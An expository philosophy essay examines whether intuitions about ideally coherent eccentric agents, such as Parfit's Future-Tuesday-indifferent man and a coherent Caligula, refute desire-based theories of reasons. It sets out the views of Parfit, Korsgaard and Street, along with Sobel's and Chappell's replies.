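# How much intuitions about strange but coherent agents should count against theories of reasons

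## Coherent eccentrics and the theories of reasons they test

Philosophers who study practical reason ask what it takes for someone to have a reason to do something. Some answer that it ultimately depends on what the person wants. Others answer that certain things are worth doing or avoiding whatever anyone wants. Since the 1980s, much of the argument between them has relied on a handful of imaginary people with very odd aims, such as a man who does not mind the prospect of agony as long as it will fall on a Tuesday, or an emperor who lives to torture. These people know the facts and reason without mistakes. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics", shortened here to "coherent eccentrics". Most readers feel that such people have reason to behave differently, and the question is how much that feeling should count against a theory that implies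 they do not.

### Reasons, desires and rationality

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it moves anyone. Broome's example, in *Giving reasons and given reasons*, is the fact that walnuts will kill you, which is a reason for you not to eat them even if nobody has told you. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who started most of this dispute, doubted that anyone could define the notion further. He pointed out in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) that "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for".

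The same paper uses an example to distinguish normative reasons from people's mental states. A hotel guest jumps into a canal because he falsely believes that the building is on fire. His belief explains the jump, so he has what philosophers call a motivating reason, but he has no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he has a normative reason to stay where he is.

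Subjectivism is the view that an agent's reasons ultimately rest on that agent's own desires or other favouring attitudes. It fits much of daily life. If one person loves cold showers and another hates them, their reasons to take or avoid one seem to come from those attitudes alone. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adds the case of someone who reads a book because it explains the causes of the First World War. Without the wish to know about those causes, the person would lose that reason to read it.

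Objectivism is the view that some reasons come from the nature of what is desired or done, whatever the agent's attitudes. If a stranger has fallen in the street, for the objectivist her need is the reason to help, and a passer-by who does not care about her has that reason as much as one who does. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, takes the dispute to be about whether people's likes and dislikes are ultimately what make their options reason-giving, or whether the options are reason-giving already.

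People often want things out of ignorance. A thirsty walker may want to drink from a well because she does not know it is poisoned. So most subjectivists appeal to what an agent would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking clearly about them, rather than to what she wants now. This standard, procedural rationality, requires being informed, consistent and good at deliberating, but it puts no limit on one's final aims. A gambler who stakes her rent money can meet it if she knows the odds, has consistent preferences and chooses effective means to her ends. Substantive rationality also requires the right final aims, or a proper response to the reasons there are. By that standard, one may ask whether the gambler should care more about keeping her home.

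Subjectivists cannot build the substantive standard into their theory, because then some aims would be right regardless of what anyone wants. They can use only the procedural standard, so an eccentric must be informed and consistent to test their theory. If the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays had simply failed to think about it, a subjectivist could reply that he would care once he did.

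### The agents, and why they are so odd

Three of the standard agents would mainly harm themselves. Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday indifference cares equally about all of his future except Tuesdays, so he would book a painful operation for next Tuesday rather than a much milder one for Wednesday, though he knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as anyone would. Parfit later simplified the case to an agent who foresees a period of agony and, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire to avoid it. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard added an anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to live on, and who holds this preference consistently and with full knowledge of the consequences.

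Other eccentrics are dangerous. Gibbard's Caligula wants other people to suffer and has no conflicting aim. In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of a finger, and denied that this preference is contrary to reason. John Rawls's grass-counter is harmless. He is a clever man who supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems, and his only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns.

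The rival theories are very hard to tell apart when applied to ordinary people. Subjectivists and objectivists agree that a woman with toothache has a reason to see a dentist, but subjectivists say this is because she wants the pain to stop, and objectivists say it is because of what the pain is like for her. Parfit used this overlap to explain how so many people could have come to believe, wrongly in his view, that desires provide all our reasons. Most of what people want is in some way worth having. Even when it is not, getting it may please them and missing it may distress or distract them, so an objectivist will usually find some reason to satisfy a desire. The theories can still differ on how strong the reason is, since people often want the lesser thing more. But those differences are hard to assess, and a case where someone will be in pain but has no desire to avoid it gives a much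 cleaner test.

Parfit raised the reasonable worry that the Tuesday man may be too contrived for anyone's reaction to him to be worth having. He answered it by comparing the man to more familiar people. Many people care less about a pain the further off it is, and will knowingly choose a worse one in a few weeks over a lesser one this afternoon. Now imagine a man who cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Nobody is like this, but he is a cruder version of many people, and so is the Tuesday man. That seems a good answer to the charge that asking about such a man makes no sense, but it leaves open whether people's answers are reliable.

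### The argument in three lines

Edward lays out Parfit's argument about agony in numbered steps, and the same shape serves for the rest of the cast:

1. Subjectivism implies that this agent has no reason to do X.
2. This agent plainly does have a reason to do X.
3. So subjectivism is false.

For the agent who foresees agony, X is taking steps to avoid it. For the anorexic, X is eating, and for Caligula, X is leaving his victims alone. The argument is valid in each case, so anyone who wants to keep subjectivism has to reject line 1 or line 2.

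*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* records two familiar complaints about theories that build reasons out of the agent's own judgments, namely that they allow too few reasons and that they allow too many. The three lines above make the first complaint. Someone making the second says that subjectivism gives Caligula a reason to torture and that he plainly has no such reason. The first complaint is a problem for the claim that there is no reason without a desire, while the second is a problem for the claim that an informed and coherent desire is always enough to supply a reason. A philosopher could drop either claim and keep the other.

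Someone faced with the three-line argument can respond in five ways. The simplest is to accept both premises and give up the theory. Parfit does this and thinks everyone should.

There are two ways to attack line 1. The first is to deny that the agent is possible. If nobody could be informed, consistent and still indifferent to future agony, then subjectivism never leaves anyone without a reason to avoid it. The second is to allow that the agent is possible and show that subjectivism still gives him that reason. David Sobel does this for agony by appealing to the desire the agent will have when the agony arrives. Not every subjectivist can accept this move. Shemmer (2020) explains in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* that subjectivists disagree about whether the reasons a person will have later bear on what that person should do now.

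The last two responses challenge line 2. Explaining an intuition away means showing why it would seem true even if it were false. Perhaps readers cannot really picture someone who does not mind next week's agony, and imagine an ordinary person instead without noticing. Such an explanation removes the support for line 2 without proving it wrong. Biting the bullet means saying that line 2 is wrong and that the agent has no such reason, however bad that sounds. Philosophers often do both, since it is easier to accept an unpleasant conclusion once someone has explained why it seems unpleasant, and Street's defence of the eccentrics does some of each.

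### Could there be such an agent?

The easiest way for a subjectivist to deny that the agent is possible is by definition, saying that anyone who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger is not "thinking clearly". Parfit replied that this concedes the objection, because the subjectivist now needs a list of desires that clear thinkers cannot have, and drawing up that list means deciding which desires are irrational in themselves. The subjectivist might instead predict that fully informed people would lose such desires. That may be true, but Parfit found it hard to predict and in any case not enough, since a complete theory of rationality ought to say what is wrong with a desire even if no clear thinker would ever have it.

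Another quick argument, which appeals to the meaning of "agony", rules out only indifference to agony one is in now, since a sensation that someone does not mind is not agony. A man can feel nothing today about next week's agony, even though he knows he will then be desperate for it to stop, as Parfit says in a passage that Sobel quotes.

The Kantian denial is far more ambitious. Kantian constructivists, in Walden's description, hold that anyone who uses practical reason at all is committed to specific duties. Street, a Humean constructivist, denies that practical reason as such commits anyone to much. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a commentary on an article of Street's, compares three views of a coherent Caligula. Kantians think he could not exist. Humeans think he could, and that he could then have a reason to torture. Realists, who believe in values independent of anyone's mind, think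 he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values.

Christine Korsgaard of Harvard makes the best-known modern case for the Kantian side. An animal with an urge acts on it, but a person can step back and ask whether the urge is a reason to act, and she cannot go ahead while she is asking. To answer, she needs a standard. Korsgaard finds it in the person's "practical identity", a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as "mother", "Catholic" or "psychiatrist". A psychiatrist, for example, has a rule against betraying a patient's confidence. On Korsgaard's view, someone with no such description would have no way to tell urges from reasons.

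The argument so far does not show that Caligula is mistaken, since he may value himself as a connoisseur of suffering. Korsgaard admits that, up to this point, it requires a reflective agent to act on some law but leaves the content of that law open. The law could be to follow the desire of the moment, or to look after one's own interests over a lifetime.

Korsgaard's next step tries to close that gap. People can give up particular identities, such as membership of a church or profession, but they cannot give up the need for some identity. That need comes from being human, in the sense of being an animal that reflects and must have reasons. According to Korsgaard, it can matter whether the connoisseur lives up to his calling only if it matters that a creature like him has something to live by. If he denies that this matters, he undermines every reason he has and is left with nothing to act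 on. So he must value his own humanity. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant argued similarly that people take things to be important because those things are important to them, and so they must take themselves to be important. Korsgaard later restated the point in *Valuing Our Humanity*, saying that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value that we necessarily place on ourselves. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* refines this by arguing that agents universally value their identity as potential citizens of Kant's "kingdom of ends", the community of all rational beings, rather than freedom in itself.

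The hardest step in the argument is extending it to other people. Suppose that Caligula values his own humanity. To be consistent, he must admit that his victim's humanity is a source of reasons for the victim, but not that it is a source of reasons for him. Korsgaard grants this, and tries to show that it does give him reasons by arguing that reasons are public. Her model is Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a language that only one person could ever understand. To mean something by a word, one must be able to use it wrongly, and nothing would count as using a purely private sign wrongly. Korsgaard thinks that reasons are like meanings in this way, and that whatever can bind one person must be able to bind another. When the victim asks the torturer how he would like the same treatment, the torturer cannot hear the words as mere noise. He sees that he would resent it and would think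 his tormentor obliged to stop, simply because he is someone, which is equally true of the victim.

The main objection is that understanding a reason is not the same as having it. A chess player can see exactly why her opponent needs to save the bishop and still take it. Caligula can likewise follow his victim's plea, agree that the victim has every reason to want the torture to end, and carry on. He may even need to recognise that the victim is someone in order to enjoy the torture. The example already belongs to this debate, since *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces it to a 1999 article in which Gibbard discussed Korsgaard's Kantian lectures.

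One can also reject an earlier step, the claim that agents must value their own humanity. Nobody can value anything without oxygen, but it does not follow that everyone must value oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard would reply that humanity is the source of a person's reasons and not just a condition of having them, and perhaps that helps. The step from one person's reasons to another's looks weaker, and without it a coherent Caligula is still possible.

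Even if Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity succeeded completely, it would not rule out every coherent eccentric. A man can value humanity and still count blades of grass. Nor does it follow directly that someone who values himself now must care what happens to him on a future Tuesday, though Korsgaard has some basis for arguing that he must, since she also holds that an acting self cannot exist only at a single moment.

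### What is supposed to be wrong with them

Readers who recoil from such an agent may think that he has a reason to act otherwise, that he is irrational, or that he is immoral. Only the first of these claims is line 2 of the argument.

The hotel guest shows that what a person has reason to do can differ from what it is rational for them to do. Given what he believed, it may have been rational of him to jump, but he had no reason to. Parfit also gives the reverse case, in which a dangerous treatment would save your life but you do not know it. You have most reason to take the treatment, but it would be irrational to do so. In both examples the difference comes from ignorance or error, and Parfit held that it disappears once a person knows the relevant facts. The eccentrics do know them, but a defender of the procedural standard disputes that the difference then disappears. On that standard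 the Tuesday man is not irrational, because he is informed and consistent, but whether he has a reason to choose Wednesday is still open. Insisting that he is perfectly rational therefore does not yet answer the three-line argument, nor is calling him crazy enough to make that argument.

The word "irrational" also causes trouble because people use it at different strengths. In 1984 Parfit used it for anything open to rational criticism, though he noted that people ordinarily reserve it for the strongest such criticism, much as they reserve "wicked" for the strongest moral criticism. Gibbard denies that any fixed list of criteria can define the word because, as Eriksson (1995, in Swedish) explains, one can grant that something meets the criteria and still sensibly ask whether it is rational.

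Caligula can also be charged with immorality, but Parfit wrote that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. A subjectivist can call Caligula a monster and still deny that he has any reason to stop, and Sobel observes that many subjectivists accept that people have reasons to be moral only if they happen to have the right concerns. Getting from Caligula's wickedness to line 2 requires an extra premise, that whoever acts wrongly has a reason not to. Many philosophers find that premise obvious, but a subjectivist can be expected to reject it. The agent who foresees his own agony wrongs nobody, and the claim that he has a reason to avoid it doesn't depend on morality. Sobel counts this as an advantage of the agony case, because more people accept that reason than accept any reason to be moral, and they are surer of it.

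## Parfit: the intuitions refute desire-based theories

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit gave three arguments against subjectivism. Sobel notes that Parfit called only the agony argument "decisive". In that argument, Parfit claims that someone indifferent to future agony plainly has a reason to avoid it, though subjectivism implies that they have none.

The other two arguments are easier to resist. In the "All or None" argument, Parfit says that if desires give people reasons, it cannot matter what the desires are for, so either every desire that survives ideal deliberation gives a reason or none does. If every one did, somebody could have a decisive reason to put himself in agony for its own sake. Parfit finds this absurd and concludes that no desire ever gives anyone a reason. A subjectivist can reply that some desires differ from others in a way that matters. The "Incoherence" argument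 asks, roughly, why subjectivists insist on informed desires if no fact about a thing could make it worth wanting. A subjectivist with no answer would have a poorly motivated theory, but it might still be true. The agony argument is harder to resist because a single reason that everybody has, whatever they want, is enough to refute a theory about all reasons.

### From Tuesdays to agony

Parfit (1995), in *Interview with Derek Parfit*, explained what is wrong with choosing agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on another day. The agony will be much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and the fact that it will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

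Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, points out that subjectivists can also object to the line the man draws around Tuesdays if, like Michael Smith, they require people to treat like cases alike. But the man could meet that requirement by no longer caring about agony on any future day, which Chappell thinks would only make his error worse. The agony case has no arbitrary line to object to, so a subjectivist has to address the indifference itself.

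Such indifference may be less strange than it sounds. Parfit observed that many people who believed in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and Hell seemed near.

Parfit cared more about what the indifferent person should want than about what he should do. Replying to the philosopher Julia Markovits in *Responses* in 2017, he said that he objected to subjectivism mainly because it gives nobody any reason to want anything for its own sake, and less because of the case of the strange agent. Suppose you remember being burnt or whipped. According to subjectivists, nothing about what that was like gives you a reason to want never to go through it again. You do want that, as nearly everyone does, but on their view you just happen to want it.

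If this is right, the eccentrics matter less than they seem to. They illustrate a fault in what subjectivism says about ordinary people, and someone who distrusts every intuition about bizarre agents still has to address that fault. But the objection about ordinary people also has a weakness, which becomes clear when we ask whether Parfit begs the question.

Markovits answered that a desire is justified when it belongs to a coherent web of desires. Parfit replied that coherence cannot justify desires in the way it justifies beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, at least one must be false, but desires conflict only when they cannot both be satisfied. Someone who wants to save one person's life and another person's sight, and cannot do both, has made no mistake in wanting both. Parfit added that coherence looks like the wrong sort of reason. If you ask why you should want to avoid agony, "because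 you would be having sensations you intensely dislike" is a much better answer than "because it would make your desires fit together".

Parfit also rejected the appeal to future desires. The theories he was attacking count only what a person wants now, or would want now after deliberating. He thought that someone who also counts future desires may really be an objectivist, who believes that we have reason to promote our future well-being whether or not we care about it now, and that well-being consists partly in getting what we want. Parfit hoped that this was Markovits's view. Sobel, whose own answer relies on future desires, thinks that one can appeal to them without being an objectivist.

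### Why trust the intuition?

In a passage that Sobel quotes, Parfit treats it as undeniable that the nature of agony gives us reason to want to escape it. He is confident because a subjectivist who denies this must rely on some premise that supports subjectivism, and Parfit is surer of the claim about agony than of any such premise.

The support for subjectivism is weaker than it looks, because objectivists can explain just as well why people usually have reason to get what they want. The remaining support comes from theoretical worries about objectivism. John Mackie, the best-known sceptic about objective value, objected that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. It is also unclear how anyone could find out about them. Both are real difficulties, but a person can reasonably be more sure that being burnt is worth avoiding than about what the universe may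 contain.

Parfit answered the puzzle about knowledge by arguing that some normative truths are self-evident. Chappell explains that a claim is self-evident in this sense if fully understanding it is enough to justify believing it, even if it isn't obvious to everyone. Following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, Parfit thought we can know that pain is bad without running an experiment, just as we can know that two and two make four. We use our senses to detect things that could have been otherwise, but we don't need to detect necessary truths that way. People can still be wrong about what is self-evident, so the most Parfit can claim is that careful thought supports the intuition.

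Parfit gave the thought about agony an even more basic role. Smith's *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* quotes the opening of *On What Matters*, where Parfit says that people have to learn the concept of a reason by thinking thoughts that use it. The example he gives is that agony is something everyone has reason to want to escape, whatever the circumstances. On this account, someone who doubts the claim about agony is doubting one of the examples from which people learn what a reason is.

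We are extremely confident that agony is worth avoiding, but we formed that confidence among people who want to avoid it, and Parfit needs the claim to hold for someone who does not want to avoid it at all. He can reply that when people explain why agony is worth avoiding, they describe what it is like and rarely mention their own desire to avoid it. That seems true, but on his own account part of what agony is like is that the person intensely dislikes it. Parfit held that a sensation nobody disliked would not be bad, and that we have no reasons to like or dislike our sensations. So even on the objectivist's account, the badness of agony involves an attitude. The claim about the indifferent person may well be true, but it is less certain than the claim about the rest of us, and therefore closer in certainty to subjectivism's premises.

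### If even agony doesn't matter

Parfit also thought that denying the claim had drastic implications. If what agony is like gives us no reason to want to avoid it, then presumably nothing else gives us a reason to care about it. He told Markovits that "if even agony doesn't matter, nothing matters".

*Normativity* (Parfit 2006) retells a story from R. M. Hare about a young Swiss visitor who had come to believe that nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and that since he was plainly concerned about many things, he could not mean what he had said. Parfit thought that Hare had answered a different question, because the visitor might know that he cared about things and still wonder whether he had any reason to. When Parfit says that subjectivism implies that nothing matters, he means that it implies nobody has any reason to care about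 anything, not that nobody would care.

Understood this way, the claim follows fairly directly from his main objection, but subjectivists, unlike nihilists, still believe in reasons to act. On their view, a woman who wants to finish her novel has a real reason to sit down and write. Chappell doubts that they can keep such reasons. He says that "If you want X, do Y" passes on to Y whatever is worth pursuing in X, so if nothing is worth wanting, there is nothing to pass on, as in an irrigation system with no water. A subjectivist will answer that the woman's desire is the water. Chappell assumes that value has to come from something other than the wanting, but that is what the two sides disagree about.

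There may also be positions that Parfit's choice leaves out. Sepielli's *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a review of a volume of essays on Parfit, singles out an argument by Larry Temkin, who thinks that values come in many degrees of robustness between full objectivity and nihilism. Values that depend on minds, or that not everyone shares, could still be worth something. Parfit had also said that "normative naturalism", the view that normative facts are natural facts, was close to nihilism. In his 2017 replies, after reading David Copp's defence of naturalism, he said he had meant only naturalists who deny that there are any irreducibly normative facts, and that Copp was not one of them.

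Parfit's claim that nothing would matter if subjectivism were true adds less evidence against subjectivism than it seems to. It counts against the theory only if we are already confident that something matters in Parfit's sense, and our best example is agony. Readers who are sure that agony matters in this sense have already rejected subjectivism, and those who are unsure will hardly be surer that anything does.

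### Disagreement and the hope of convergence

If anyone who fully understands the claim about agony is justified in believing it, Parfit needs to explain why able philosophers reject the view of reasons he drew from it. In his review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, Mark van Roojen writes that Parfit found disagreement with Bernard Williams, Gibbard, Peter Railton, Street and Nietzsche deeply unsettling. Parfit admitted in that volume that if disagreements with people as likely to be right as he was could not be resolved, he might have strong reason to doubt that he was the one who was right.

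Parfit had several ways of making the disagreement look smaller. Williams had argued that all reasons are "internal", meaning that they depend on the agent's own motivations. Parfit suggested that Williams lacked the concept of any other kind of reason and so could not have denied that there were any. Van Roojen replies that Williams's arguments, which others have since developed, need answering whatever Williams had in mind. Parfit also listed ten ways people come to think they are subjectivists without really believing the theory. Answering Markovits, he added another, which is forgetting that the theory counts only present desires. In the third volume, he argued that he, Railton and Gibbard had come to agree on most of what had divided them. But that agreement was mainly about what kind of facts or properties normative claims involve, and van Roojen doubts that it went very deep. Even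 if it did, other equally able philosophers remain unconvinced.

Parfit hoped, and predicted, that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. If so, actual disagreement would show only that these conditions are not all met.

How informative this prediction is depends on what counts as a distorting influence. If anything that stops a person from seeing that agony matters counts as one, convergence about agony is guaranteed but isn't evidence of anything. If we identify distorting influences without looking at people's conclusions, the prediction could turn out false, and Nietzsche is a serious problem for it. Parfit tried to play down Nietzsche's disagreement about whether suffering is bad. Andrew Huddleston argued that the disagreement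 was real, and Sepielli thinks Huddleston's argument succeeds. But Sepielli also suggests that Parfit could read Nietzsche as asking which values are good for us to adopt rather than which are correct.

The eccentrics also cause trouble for Parfit's prediction of convergence. He needs them to be possible, since otherwise subjectivism never gives the wrong verdict about them. Someone who does not care about future agony might still believe that he has a reason to avoid it, so he need not disagree with Parfit. But we can almost as easily imagine an eccentric who is informed, consistent and reflective and who also denies having the reason. Parfit could say that this person is not thinking clearly, but he objected when subjectivists dismissed inconvenient desires that way, and he would now be doing the same with an inconvenient belief. If he limits his prediction to human beings, convergence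 might only show that human beings have similar minds.

Agreement that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony would not settle which theory of reasons is correct, because people can agree on this and still disagree about why it is true. Sobel, for example, agrees with Parfit about agony but remains a subjectivist.

Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, thinks that Parfit should never have let so much depend on agreement. On his view, Parfit concedes the sceptic's first step and then relies on a distinction that cannot stop the sceptic. Chappell would say instead that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge. This position is more stable, because it treats an eccentric who disagrees as someone with the wrong kind of psychology. But a reflective eccentric could say the same about us. So the hope of convergence gives the intuition little support. The intuition's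 authority has to come from how compelling the claim about agony is on reflection, and Parfit's worry about his opponents is a reason to be less than fully confident even in that claim.

### The man who wants to torture a puppy

Chappell finds the agony argument persuasive but more ambitious than necessary. It requires that everyone have at least one reason, so it is an argument against nihilists as well as subjectivists. In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), he instead examines what people should do according to subjectivism.

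Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy. He knows that the puppy would suffer extreme pain and that he would feel sick and later loathe himself. Nothing else is at stake. Chappell takes it as obvious that Bob would not be going against reason if he left the puppy alone. Now suppose that Bob is firmly determined to torture puppies and, after reflection, endorses this as his supreme aim, ahead of his own future happiness. Desire-based theories then imply that he ought to torture the puppy and would be going against reason if he refrained.

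The premise here is very weak. Someone can accept it without accepting that Bob has a reason to spare the puppy, that the puppy's pain matters, or that there are any reasons at all. Even a nihilist can accept it, because if there are no reasons, refraining cannot be contrary to them. To accept the agony argument, a doubter must accept that there is a reason that does not depend on what anyone wants, which is the sort of thing many doubters find mysterious. People often become subjectivists because they want to believe in as little as possible, so they may not mind hearing that they have left a reason out. They may mind more when they notice that their theory also implies requirements, including a requirement that Bob do this.

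In the comments under the post, one reader asked whether a determination is really a desire. Chappell answered that he meant any motivational state that leads to action when combined with beliefs about means. Another reader cited Mark Schroeder, whose version of subjectivism does not make the strength of a reason depend on the strength of the desire behind it. On that view, Bob's wish not to feel sick gives him a reason to refrain, which might even be the weightier reason. Chappell suggested removing that wish from the story. The reader replied that almost any other desire could supply some reason to refrain, so the result would depend on how Schroeder weighs reasons. The puppy argument therefore works best against the simple view that people have most reason to do what would satisfy their strongest informed desires.

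Subjectivists could also respond that there are no reasons without desires while denying that every coherent desire gives a reason. On this view, Bob would have no reason to torture the puppy, but someone indifferent to agony would still have no reason to avoid it. This would be a substantial concession, since subjectivists would have to explain what disqualifies Bob's desire without saying that its object is not worth wanting.

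The verdict on Bob may sound so absurd partly because "Bob ought to torture the puppy" sounds like moral approval, when a subjectivist means only that Bob's aims support torturing it. Chappell partly allows for this by making the torture ruin Bob's own life, so that it looks foolish as well as cruel, but some of the horror is probably still moral.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Parfit describes a person whose desires give him no reason to avoid agony, then asserts that the person has such a reason anyway. The obvious objection from subjectivists is that Parfit seems to be using the denial of their theory as a premise.

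The usual reply is that anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one of its premises, so this is a fault in Parfit's argument only if it is a fault in all valid arguments. The reply is correct, but it doesn't fully defend his argument, because some valid arguments are useless, such as "Subjectivism is false, therefore subjectivism is false." A premise is useful if people can have grounds for accepting it before they have made up their minds about the conclusion.

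The premise that the indifferent person has a reason to avoid agony passes this test. It leaves open where the reason comes from. People who have never heard of subjectivism believe it, and Sobel believes it while defending subjectivism, which would be very odd if the premise simply meant that subjectivism was false. Chappell's premise about Bob passes even more easily.

Parfit's main objection is weaker. It relies on the claim that the nature of agony gives us a reason to want to avoid it. On this claim, the reason comes from what agony is like and not from anything we want, which is already the objectivist's view. An undecided reader may still find the claim compelling, but a subjectivist can fairly reply that it restates the dispute. The strange agent is therefore a more neutral test, although Parfit thought he was the less important part of the case. Without him, both sides can agree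 that ordinary people have reason to avoid agony, and each can explain it in its own way.

The charge is most serious where Parfit uses the thought about agony to teach the concept of a reason. If understanding the word requires accepting that thought, then nobody who understands the word can disagree with him, and a critic who thinks she disagrees must be talking about something else. He came close to saying this about Williams. But Street and others seem to understand the claim when they deny it about the eccentric. Smith concludes that because Parfit's views support one another so closely, the best a critic can do is state carefully where the fundamental disagreement lies. That may be too pessimistic, since the agony case can move people who are undecided and subjectivists who find that they agree with Parfit about it. If a subjectivist considers the indifferent person and still thinks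 that person has no reason to avoid the agony, Parfit can do little more than ask her to think about it again.

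## Street: the verdict is acceptable once the agent is fully imagined

Sharon Street reconsidered the case in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She concluded that a coherent eccentric can lack reasons that Parfit found undeniable and have reasons that most people find monstrous. She argued that these verdicts seem absurd largely because readers don't imagine the eccentrics in enough detail.

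### What makes something a reason

Street's theory starts from the "practical point of view", the standpoint of any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that she tries to describe this standpoint without assuming that anything in particular is worth valuing. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argued that constructivism, already familiar in ethics and political philosophy, is also a distinct account of normative truth. On this account, a normative claim is true when it is "entailed from within the practical point of view" (Street, quoted in Schwartz and Velasco).

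According to Street, a fact X is a reason for an agent to do Y if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons. The fact that the judgment withstands this scrutiny is what makes X a reason, and nothing outside her standpoint has to support it.

Street holds that these judgments, unlike ordinary beliefs, motivate people by their nature, and she equates valuing something with taking oneself to have reason to promote it (*Applications in Metaethics*, a 2013 Harvard seminar handout). So the formula is still subjectivist, even though it mentions judgments rather than desires.

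Street explains "withstanding scrutiny" with an example. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and she knows that a plane is the only way to do it. Street thinks that she cannot also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to board one. If she says that she has no reason, she has not really made the judgment about Rome. Caring about the means is part of having an end, so she isn't breaking a rule of reasoning that somebody else might reject. Street says that even if the woman didn't know a plane was the only way, she would still have a reason to board one, because this follows from her own judgment together with the facts.

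An agent's judgments can also conflict. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to the deeper judgment, where depth depends on how strongly the woman holds the judgment and how central it is to everything else she values. In any normal case, the judgment about living a long and healthy life is deeper, so she should not eat the chili.

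Caligula judges that a prisoner's screams are a reason to tighten the rack. In a real tyrant, this judgment would probably conflict with his other judgments. He might want his people to love him, or want to rule justly, and hold those aims more deeply than his taste for screaming. The coherent Caligula has no such aims, so his judgment survives and the screams are a reason for him to tighten the rack. The prisoner's pain is not a reason for him to stop, because nothing he values supports the judgment that it is.

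The formula gives a clear answer about Caligula because he is so consistent, but it is harder to apply to someone whose judgments conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that he ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that he ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Neither judgment is deep enough to override the other. On Street's account, people who contradict themselves this directly have made no genuine judgment, so he seems to have no reason to eat either dish, even though both are cheap and nourishing.

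### From "by his own lights" to "he has a reason"

Street says that she builds no values into her account and only describes what valuing is. *Applications in Metaethics* disputes this. Suppose you judge that your neighbour has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that she can only get there by plane. Then, in your judgment, she has a reason to board a plane. It doesn't follow that she actually has one, since you might be wrong about her. Why would it follow when you make the same judgments about yourself?

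Street answers that we are asking only about this agent's reasons, and that an agent should, in an important sense, be identified with her strongest and most central values. The handout replies that this is itself an intuition about reasons. That seems right, and it matters a good deal for Caligula. Parfit can agree that Caligula has reason to torture by his own lights. But he denies that Caligula therefore has a reason to torture, and no description of what valuing involves will show that this follows. Street may still be right that Caligula has such a reason, but, like Parfit, she needs a normative intuition to support her view.

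A different worry is that the formula might imply the rival view, that some reasons don't depend on attitudes. Plenty of people judge that another person's agony would be a reason for them to help even if they didn't care about it. If that judgment withstands scrutiny in light of all their other judgments, the formula seems to make it true. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, Street replies that no such judgment could withstand scrutiny. Anyone who values things can also ask where her values came from, and Street thinks that a realist has no good account of how evolved creatures came to value the right things. The reply depends entirely on that evolutionary argument. Without it, an objectivist whose judgments are coherent would be awkward for Street in much the same way as Caligula is.

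### Four replies about Caligula

Street first points out that an ideally coherent Caligula's beliefs and values must fit together perfectly, which is unlikely to be true of any actual human being. So she does not have to say that the historical emperor, or a sadist in the news, has good reason to carry on. Such a person may well have some deeper commitment that conflicts with his cruelty, and if so, by Street's formula he has a reason to stop, whether or not he has noticed it.

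This is reassuring, but it doesn't answer the three-line argument, which requires only that an agent like Caligula be possible, and Street accepts that he is. The reassurance also relies on a guess about human psychology. Someone might be so nearly coherent, and so thoroughly cruel, that his remaining inconsistencies had nothing to do with his victims.

In her next reply, Street asks us to imagine Caligula in full detail. Most readers start with something like a deranged neighbour, an otherwise ordinary man who does terrible things, and assume that part of him would be appalled by what he does. If so, Street agrees that he has reason to stop. The coherent Caligula has no such part. He has never felt pity or shame, and none of his affections or ambitions would give him pause, however long he thought about it. He is much more like an alien than a neighbour, and Street thinks it is far less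 absurd to say that an alien's reasons differ from ours.

One could go further and tie reasons to the species. The philosophy blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* favors a version of constructivism on which evolution gave human beings certain basic values, and reasons that bind every human being follow from those values. Aliens would have reasons of their own. This fits the thought that Caligula is hardly one of us, but it would be a large change to Street's theory. If Caligula is biologically human but lacks the usual values, her formula gives him no reason to stop, whereas the species view would give him one only because of what other people value.

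Imagining Caligula as an alien certainly weakens the feeling that he must be confused. A commenter under the same post mentions aliens who hunt humans for sport, and it would be odd to suppose that they had made a mistake in their reasoning. But the extra detail is all about Caligula. It changes nothing about the prisoner on the rack, and an objectivist thinks that the reason to stop comes from the prisoner. Someone who was sure that the prisoner's agony counted against tightening the rack may become less sure after imagining the alien, but she could also conclude that aliens can be blind to reasons.

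Street's third reply is that Caligula's reasons are his and not ours. As with Bob and the puppy, we can say that he has a reason to torture without expressing approval. His reason does not give us one to share his aim, admire it or leave him to it. Our own values give us every reason to condemn him and to stop him by force.

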